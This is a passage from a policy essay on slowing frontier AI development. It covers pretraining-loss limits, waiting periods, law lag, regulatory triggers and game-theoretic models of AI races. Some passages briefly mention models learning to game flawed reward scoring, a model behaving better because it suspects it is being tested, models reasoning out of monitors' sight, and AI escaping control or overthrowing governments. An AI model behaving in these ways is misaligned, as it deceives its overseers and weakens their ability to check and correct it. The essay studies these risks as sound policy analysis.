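OpenAI's numbers show a more dramatic change, in pretraining loss. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that typically gives the right token a 40% chance has a loss of about 0.92, and one that gives it 48% has a loss of about 0.73. (Perplexity, another common measure, is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" and loss are the same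 thing.)

In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a 2026 analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast, with an uncertainty range of four to ten times. But improvement in capability scores did not speed up nearly as much, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, and researchers don't agree on why.

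A backlog of ordinary human work may explain the bend. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If that backlog produced much of the fall in loss, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used it up. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

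Google DeepMind reviewed its own progress in October 2026 and found no significant speed-up, the news site Decrypt reported. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. By the end of November, however, DeepMind was crediting self-improvement for Gemini's latest leap, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

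DeepMind's October result and METR's could both be right, since the companies may use AI in their research to different degrees. But if AI help alone could double the pace, it would be odd for a company where AI writes most of the code to see no effect. On the public evidence, AI probably now speeds up research at one leading company by a meaningful amount, but how much, and whether the effect is growing, is still uncertain.

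### Chips, loss and test scores

A limit on the total number of chips would restrict more of AI development than any of the alternatives, because developers need chips to train models, run experiments and operate AI systems that do research. It would also be the least selective option, because it would restrict safety research and services to customers, which use the same chips.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest limiting only the compute that a company uses to make AI more capable, which means someone has to decide what work counts. They would rather include some harmless work by mistake than leave out work that speeds up AI, and they accept that companies would try to relabel their activities. They don't count everything an AI company does, though that would be the simplest definition, because they want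 companies to be able to use the remaining compute for safety and for serving outside users.

A limit could instead apply to the result of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes using pretraining loss. He argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a good predictor on a great deal of data, and that other techniques mainly harness it. Loss measures how well the model predicts in a single number. It doesn't max out the way tests do, and developers can measure it before any further training. Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross each limit until people have made concrete progress in understanding and monitoring AI.

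Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's measure, which suggests where a limit might matter, though he doesn't know what those capabilities will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI's best internal model stood at 0.732 in November 2026. If its loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. Developers would have to agree on a limit in that range very quickly for it to stop anything.

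Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has three objections to it as a limit. One is that it misses everything that happens after pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score. This can improve a model enormously while its pretraining loss stays where it was, as Kaplan's figures for older models show:

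| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data, so the Claude losses can't be compared with the others. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a considerably more capable model.

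Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A company could change the last phase of pretraining, or train partly for something other than predicting the next token, and end up with a worse loss but an equally good product. Customers wouldn't notice, because they never see the loss. But a company could only look worse on a broad test of capability by selling a worse product or lying.

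Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to every Z in the test. Auditors would catch that trick at once, but subtler ones might be hard even to classify as cheating. Comparisons between companies can also mislead without anyone cheating. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict. Larsen and colleagues think a competent third party could fix this with a shared set of test data.

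Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining could make AI more dangerous. Developers would shift to reinforcement learning on smaller models, and any flaw in how they score a task can teach a model to raise its score in ways they never intended. Kaplan compared four recent Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. According to 凤凰网, they scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from smallest to largest, on an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. That fits his argument, but the evidence is weak because there are only four models and the largest was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested, which might make any model behave better.

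Pachocki worries, conversely, that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which people currently rely on reading to catch bad behaviour. Kaplan accepts this but replies that better pretraining will also improve the AI models that monitor other models. He thinks it is riskier to hold back pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted.

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, support a limit on loss anyway, as one part of a larger set of rules. They worry more about the overhang, meaning progress that developers have made but not yet used. If a cap holds for a year while efficiency grows sixfold, developers can make a sixfold jump the day it ends. Somebody could also steal or leak the methods in the meantime. They still think the delay is worth having unless the later rush does more harm than the extra time did good,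 and they would prefer to limit algorithmic research as well.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but base limits on capability scores after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is contributing to AI research. Capability tests avoid the problem with o3 and GPT-4.5 because they measure the finished model. But this also means a company has to build the model before it can find out that the model is over the limit, and by then someone can steal it or use it.

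Good tests are also getting harder to make, including tests of the abilities that matter to automated research, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. People can disagree about a result even when they have the same data. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research, and in August 2026 the company judged that its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold in July. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

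Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies make such judgements less private by publishing how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate compute. These figures would help regulators anticipate a speed-up. Limits based on them would have the same weakness as Westover and Sheffield's proposal, because a company has some freedom to decide which work counts as AI's and which as its employees'.

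### Waiting periods

A waiting period avoids most of these problems of measurement, because everyone can count days. It is a fixed time during which a new model may not be used to build its successor. In November 2026 Anthropic adopted one of 14 days for any model that advances the frontier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the period proposed for law is 60 to 90 days. (Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive.)

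If a company takes 120 days to get from one frontier model to the next, having to wait before using the new model in its research would lengthen that cycle by at most 12% for a 14-day wait, 50% for 60 days and 75% for 90 days. The slowdown would be that large only if all research stopped during the wait. Staff would keep working with the previous model, so the company would lose only the extra help that the new model would have provided.

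If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *w* days adds *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days to the cycle. If the new model speeds up research by 20%, a 90-day wait adds only 15 days.

| Waiting period | Longest possible addition to a 120-day cycle | If the new model doubles the pace of research | If the new model speeds up research by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% | 6% | 2% |
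| 60 days | 50% | 25% | 8% |
| 90 days | 75% | 38% | 13% |

The effect could be even smaller. A company can start preparing its next model before the current one is finished, and it may need some of those weeks for safety tests anyway. It could also argue that a modest update doesn't advance the frontier, so a law would have to define how large an improvement triggers the waiting period. Larsen and colleagues point out that waiting creates its own overhang, because the company has a more capable model than the one it is using.

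A waiting period slows a developer very little while AI contributes little to research, and more as that contribution grows. It therefore limits the feedback that could cause an intelligence explosion more than it limits AI progress in general. If a developer has to wait 90 days before using each new model to help build the next, there can be at most four rounds a year, however fast the models work. With Anthropic's 14 days, there could be 26.

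## Can laws and treaties be made fast enough?

A waiting period can bind every developer only after a legislature has passed it, and legislatures are slow. Law lag, which legal scholars also call the pacing problem, is the delay between a technical change and the rules made in response. The American law professor Gary Marchant, in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), blamed it partly on legislators, who write for current technology as though it won't change, and partly on legislatures, agencies and courts, which have become slower at revising old rules. For example, a US statute of 1986 let investigators read emails more than 180 days old without a search warrant. Hardly anyone stored messages for that long when Congress passed it, so old mail looked abandoned. The rule remained in the statute decades later, when people routinely kept old messages.

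Even a legislature that could act overnight would have to know what to do. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't tell what it will do. By the time they know its effects, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust from untarred roads. Governments could still have planned cities around other kinds of transport then, but they didn't yet know of any reason to.

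Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily correct later. That advice is hard to apply to a technological singularity. If an intelligence explosion takes weeks, people may not understand its effects until it is too late to change course.

### How long past decisions took

| Decision | Formal start | Signed or adopted | In force | Months from start to force |
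|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024 | 40 |
| The Act's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2026 | 64 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | By early 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 (audits from 2028) | About 12 |
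| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 25 |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | December 1973 | December 1982 | November 1994 | 251 |

These totals depend on when the count starts. California took 23 months rather than 12 if the count starts with the introduction of SB 1047, an earlier and stricter safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Formal talks on the Montreal Protocol began more than twelve years after chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone.

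The three state laws passed quickly partly because they require little. They mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires independent audits. None of them limits how fast a company may improve its models. The Montreal Protocol did restrict an industry, but only a few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest of them, DuPont, supported international limits in 1986. The danger was also no longer only a prediction, because British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985.

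Treaties can be made quickly when few countries have to agree. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days, and it was in force by October. They had already spent about five years failing to agree on a complete ban. They reached agreement quickly by leaving out underground tests, because a ban on those would have required inspections.

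Legislators also choose some of the delay. The EU set its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models to begin two years after the Act came into force, and New York left a year between signing its law and bringing it into force. Companies need some time to prepare, but a legislature in a hurry could shorten these periods without negotiating any faster.

### What happens to AI in the meantime

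If an AI capability doubles every *d* months and a law takes *n* months to come into effect, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(*n*/*d*) in that time.

People usually apply this formula to METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time. METR measures length by how long human experts take to do the tasks, which are mostly in software. It first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. At that rate, the time horizon would grow about 50-fold over the 40 months of the EU Act. If it doubled every four months, it would grow about 1,000-fold.

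Frontier models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These latest figures come from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, and Faisal (2026) reports them in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

| Time the law takes | Growth at a 7-month doubling | At 4 months | At 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
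| 12 months (SB 53) | 3-fold | 8-fold | 10-fold |
| 25 months (Montreal Protocol) | 12-fold | 76-fold | 120-fold |
| 40 months (EU AI Act) | 50-fold | 1,000-fold | 2,200-fold |

The seven-month column is the fairest one for the EU Act. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. The last column is for a bill introduced now. If its trend continued for another 40 months, models would go from tasks that take one working week to tasks that take 2,200, or more than forty years of one person's work.

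People who follow AI for a living also have trouble keeping up with this. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, the estimate for a newer model was already 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecast looked much too conservative.

The trend seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

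It is less clear how much progress a doubling of AI time horizons represents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early doublings that happened while the EU Act was being made were thus comparatively easy.

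The tasks are also skewed towards work that a computer can check. METR's update included some that need judgement, and models did badly on these. METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing a research direction is closer to these tasks than to fixing a bug, which may be why the AI Futures Project no longer relies on time horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its forecasters Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say it is unclear what horizon a model would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

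In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam makes a more damaging comparison, between estimates based on METR's tests and real work inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that models finish 80% of the time was 33 times the figure for real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times the figure at Google.

Exponential growth makes up a 33-fold gap in about five doublings, which take 18 months at 3.6 months each. If Naam were right only about the level, legislators would gain those 18 months, less than half the time the EU Act took. His claim that OpenAI's internal horizon is also growing much more slowly than the extrapolations matters more, because a longer doubling time would give legislators more time at every later date. His evidence for it covers only June to October 2026.

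The formula can't be used to predict when a law becomes useless. A duty to report serious incidents works about as well for a model with a one-month horizon as for one with a one-hour horizon. A list of dangerous capabilities, or a threshold of training compute, becomes outdated much faster. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT came out 19 months later. Legislators were able to add such rules only because the bill hadn't yet passed.

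### How much time forecasters allow

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its AI timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a great deal. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

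A bill introduced in January 2027 would take effect in January 2028 at the pace of SB 53, in February 2029 at the pace of the Montreal Protocol, and in May 2030 at the pace of the EU AI Act. If the AI Futures Project is right, even the fastest would probably take effect after the superhuman AI researcher arrives.

The forecast relies heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues used that assessment to calculate that AI is now making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Their methods now give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They warn that they published in a hurry and may have made errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions.

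The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts before. In the spring, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, a change made in only three months. In August, Kokotajlo still gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. A government that had planned a law around his August forecast would have had to revise its timetable by November.

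Ege Erdil, one of Barnett's co-authors and now a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait. In a debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil put the median date for full automation at 2040, as Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Kokotajlo thinks it probably can, while Erdil thinks the evidence for that is still weak. Erdil also thinks it's too early to pause.

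If Erdil's median is right, there is time to pass three laws as slow as the EU Act in succession and learn something from each, but a treaty as slow as the Law of the Sea would still be late. A median leaves an even chance of an earlier arrival, however, and Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. So by his estimates too, a law made at the Montreal Protocol's pace has about a one-in-five chance of coming too late. Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government arrives within a year, which is less time than any of the laws took.

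Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think it will affect society only as fast as people and organisations change. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though they are transformative. Even if a model can design a drug in a day, clinical trials still take years. If they are right, legislators have roughly as long as hospitals, schools and firms take to adopt AI.

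Slow lawmaking can hold AI back as well as let it outpace regulation, because old rules stay in force until somebody changes them. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European regulation, and he fears that drugs discovered by AI will overwhelm the system. Kapoor and colleagues also want faster drug testing, and they call for serious reform of institutions in general. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

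Their argument works well for medicine but much less well for automated AI research. An AI company can give a new model to its own researchers on the day it finishes training, without needing a licence, a clinical trial or customers. Kapoor and colleagues would answer that open-ended research is a bottleneck too. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected every paper. Legislators can rely on that result only if it still holds when their law passes. It may not, so Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly.

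### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Amodei's essay uses the Collingridge dilemma to defend Anthropic's delay in supporting stricter laws. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought that future AI might help people make biological weapons or might act dangerously on its own. But it didn't know what form these risks would take, how to test for them or how to reduce them. Laws written then would have risked "creating pointless or low-value compliance requirements" while missing the most important dangers. So Anthropic supported transparency laws first, to give legislators evidence for stricter rules later.

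Anthropic had seen something similar in its own voluntary safety policy. Amodei writes that if a company fixes its requirements in advance, the ones that hardly matter can easily take up 95% of its compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are left out. The 95% seems to be an illustration rather than a measurement. A statute is much harder to rewrite than a company policy, which can be changed in weeks.

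By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks had become clear, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had shown what AI could do in cyberattacks. He called for mandatory testing by outside experts and for government power to block dangerous models. He also worried that government action was "at least a year out of step" with AI.

The reply is that waiting for evidence uses up the time to act on it. Waiting works only if the evidence arrives early enough to make a law before the danger arrives. Amodei's own estimates don't leave that much time. He thinks a year or two more of the present trend would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and that Congress can take several years to act. His case for having waited depends on politicians moving much faster than usual, which he hopes public concern will make them do.

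The EU's experience supports both sides. The 2021 draft missed general-purpose models, as Amodei would have predicted. But if the Commission had waited for ChatGPT before proposing a law, and the process had still taken 40 months, the Act would have come into force in the spring of 2026 instead of August 2024. Similarly, in the United States, SB 1047, about which Amodei had mixed feelings, would have required annual independent audits of large developers from 2026, whereas Illinois will require them from 2028.

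Amodei's argument is strongest against detailed technical requirements, because writing them takes a good idea of what the danger looks like. It is much weaker against setting up an agency, training its inspectors or giving a court the power to stop a training run, since a government can do these things before it knows which danger will come first. Amodei accepts some of this, and wants governments to lay the foundations for a faster response. He thinks AI may soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and so require stricter rules, but he writes of those rules, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". Lifland and colleagues, who expect the superhuman AI researcher next year, want companies to pause or slow down now and governments to follow with an international agreement.

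### Ways to make law faster

Legislators can act early without relying on a guess by passing a rule with a trigger. They agree in advance on what will happen if some measurement reaches a certain value, and if it does, the rule takes effect without another vote. This lets them have the political argument while there is still time, and the restriction burdens no one if the danger never comes.

The threshold for AI-accelerated research in Anthropic's safety policy is a voluntary trigger of this kind. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that automated research is the cause. On 6 November 2026, four days before the company announced it, Cotra judged from METR's published report that Anthropic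 had already crossed the threshold. Since METR thought the models might have crossed it in July, the trigger may have come four months late, which is longer than the latest doubling time.

One problem is that the company that would have to slow down also holds the data. Even the researchers at METR and Anthropic who saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted were very unsure how to interpret it. A legal trigger would need an official with access to the raw data and the authority to decide while the experts still disagree.

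Public tests avoid the secrecy, but their results are still uncertain. Cotra's 12-hour estimate from March had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly all the tasks. At a four-month doubling time, the top of that range is more than a year of progress ahead of the bottom. If a law had set its trigger at 24 hours, lawyers could have cited this result to argue either that the model had reached the trigger or that it hadn't. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also covers only public models, sometimes long after their release, so a trigger based on it would never apply to a model that a company kept for its own research.

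Legislators can also back down when a trigger takes effect. A 1997 US law automatically cut the fees that Medicare, the public health insurer for older people, paid to doctors whenever spending grew faster than a target. Congress overrode the cuts 17 times before it abolished the formula in 2015. An AI trigger would affect companies far richer than those doctors, just when their newest product was most valuable.

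Delegation is more flexible. The legislature sets the goals, and an agency writes and revises the detailed rules. The EU Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold above which a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk, unless Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they extend the deadline. Countries in the Montreal Protocol can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind all of them without a new treaty. The protocol originally required only a 50% cut in the main ozone-destroying gases by the end of the 1990s. After votes in 1990 and 1992, rich countries had to stop making nearly all of them by 1996.

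Amodei's model for a regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration, which can keep an unsafe aircraft on the ground. An agency can hire specialists and doesn't have to start from nothing each time. But voters have less control over it than over a legislature, and its staff may come to depend on the industry for information and future jobs. In the United States, it may also lose in court. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic and political importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. An agency isn't necessarily quick, either. If a frontier model took as long to approve as a drug, the time horizon of frontier models would have doubled more than twenty times by the time it came out.

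Emergency powers are faster still. In June 2026 the US government used existing export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two released models. But officials who can act within a day can also act on bad evidence or target a company the government dislikes. Amodei wants any power to block models to come with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but hearings and appeals would slow down a process that is meant to be fast. Emergency powers also tend to remain in force after the original reasons for them have passed. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in effect more than 45 years later because each president renewed it.

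The usual protection against that is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This suits Collingridge's advice, since a mistaken early rule at least ends by itself. But renewal can become a formality. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Sometimes a useful law lapses because legislators are busy or one of them objects, as the US programme that protected chemical plants from terrorists did in July 2023. If a limit on AI had an expiry date, developers would also know when they could use everything they had saved up.

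Some governments hope that AI will speed up lawmaking. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI to draft and review laws, and expected this to make the process 70% faster. AI could also summarise thousands of public comments or find existing laws that a new one would contradict. A legislature that used AI in these ways to regulate AI companies would be relying on those companies' models for work that needs a good deal of judgement.

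Drafting is also a small part of the delay in a democracy. The EU's member states took 20 months to agree on their position on the AI Act, and the European Parliament, working at the same time, took 26. The two then negotiated for six months. Legal checks, translation, final votes and publication took the last eight. Even if AI had eliminated those eight months, the Act would have taken 32 months, or about nine doublings at the latest rate.

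## Can rival companies and countries slow down together?

Even a law passed in time binds only the developers in its jurisdiction, so a general slowdown requires developers elsewhere to slow down too. Rivals who would all prefer a slower pace can still end up racing, either because each gains by going ahead whatever the others do, or because each is willing to slow down but doubts that the others will.

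### How danger changes the game

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 3 points. If one races alone, it gets 5 and the other gets 1, and if both race, each gets 2. Then subtract the harm that each expects from an AI that escapes human control, which falls on both countries whenever either of them races. With an expected harm of 1 point, the results (A's first) are:

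| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gets one point more by racing, and the same goes for B. So they both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Trust doesn't help, because a country certain that its rival would hold back would still gain by racing.

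With an expected harm of 3 points, the results are:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A races | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. In the story, hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may run off after a hare. Each country now does best by matching the other's choice, whether that is to slow down or to race. A should slow down if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If the expected harm were 5 points, a one-in-four chance of B slowing down would be enough.

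Before counting the danger, a country gets 2 points more from racing alone than from a joint slowdown. Once the expected harm from racing exceeds 2 points, the joint slowdown is better for that country. Expected harm is probability times severity, so either stronger evidence of danger or a higher estimate of its severity can push it past that threshold. Amodei told ChinaTalk in an earlier interview that both sides would have good reason to keep going "absent very strong evidence of danger".

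Both countries have to believe in the danger, though. If country A expects a harm of 3 and country B expects 1, B races whatever A does, and A's best response is to race too. Even if both expect 3, each also has to think the other expects 3 too.

In both games, a country that slows down alone is worse off, because it gives up the prize and still faces the danger. That would change if two racers were much more dangerous than one.

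### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first superhuman AI. Each team has a randomly assigned skill level and chooses how much precaution to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Precaution slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest skill minus precaution. The winner's precaution level is the probability that its AI is safe. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

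In the most hostile case, where enmity is 1, a team minds a rival's victory as much as a disaster. If everybody knows everybody's skill, the leader can afford exactly as much precaution as its lead in skill. If it took more, the runner-up, with nothing to lose, would drop all precautions and overtake it. When skill also ranges from 0 to 1, the model's formulas give these average risks of disaster:

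| Teams | Nobody knows any team's skill, even their own | Everybody knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

In this model, having more teams makes disaster more likely because the leader has a smaller lead. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that disaster also becomes more likely when teams know how they compare with their rivals. Without that information, a team has to balance its chance of winning against the chance of disaster. But if it knows it is slightly behind, it will take more risk to catch up, so the leader has to take more risk too.

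Less hostility between rivals makes it much easier for them to slow down. If a team values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the leader can take twice as much precaution with the same lead, because the runner-up would rather lose to a careful winner than win recklessly.

In the model, teams can't agree to stop, and they gain nothing by waiting. A team that takes full precaution is completely safe, however early it builds its AI. In reality, many people want a slowdown because nobody yet knows how to take full precaution.

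### Could self-interest lead to a moratorium?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption and ask when a state would halt work on superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A pausing state avoids that risk but is less likely to win. The researchers measure the harm from losing control as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

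The formulas give two thresholds. Above the lower one, a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses, and above the higher one, it prefers to pause even if its rival races.

| Situation | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, loser keeps 30% of the value | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal rivals, winner takes all, twice the technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
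| A state that is well behind, winner takes all | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the top row, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 both pause without needing to trust each other. Human extinction is surely more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the model is roughly right, states race only if they think the risk is much less than 15% or don't trust each other.

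The last row is for a state that would win only 12% of the time if both states made the same choice. It has to fear a loss of control much more before it will pause, because pausing would give up what little chance it has of winning. If the harm from losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leading state pauses and the trailing state races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

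The model's main weakness is that if both states "pause", one of them still builds superintelligence safely and wins, whereas in a real moratorium nobody would win. A state that stopped while its rival raced would have no chance of winning and would still face the 15% risk, so it would do better to race, however bad a loss of control would be. Even states that greatly feared that loss would therefore need to trust each other to stop.

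Roussel and colleagues also assume a single round, two players and governments that each act as one person, though they acknowledge that a president facing an election may act differently. They accept that a moratorium could fail for lack of verification even if it were in every state's interest. They cite open letters, opinion polls and new AI safety institutes as evidence that fear of superintelligence is growing. But their model depends on what leaders believe, and President Trump has repeatedly dismissed such fears. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

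### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can also build an unsafe model without any rivalry. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose ten developers all want what is best for humanity, and each judges independently whether the next model is safe enough to build. It isn't, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In effect, the most optimistic developer decides for everyone, and that developer is often the one that has made the biggest mistake.

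If the developers face three such decisions, the chance that at least one of them wrongly goes ahead rises to 79%. To reduce that chance to 5% for a single decision, each developer would need an error rate of about 0.5%.

In practice, developers' errors aren't independent, because developers read the same research and use similar tests. This makes it less likely that any of them will go ahead when they shouldn't, but more likely that if one does, they all will.

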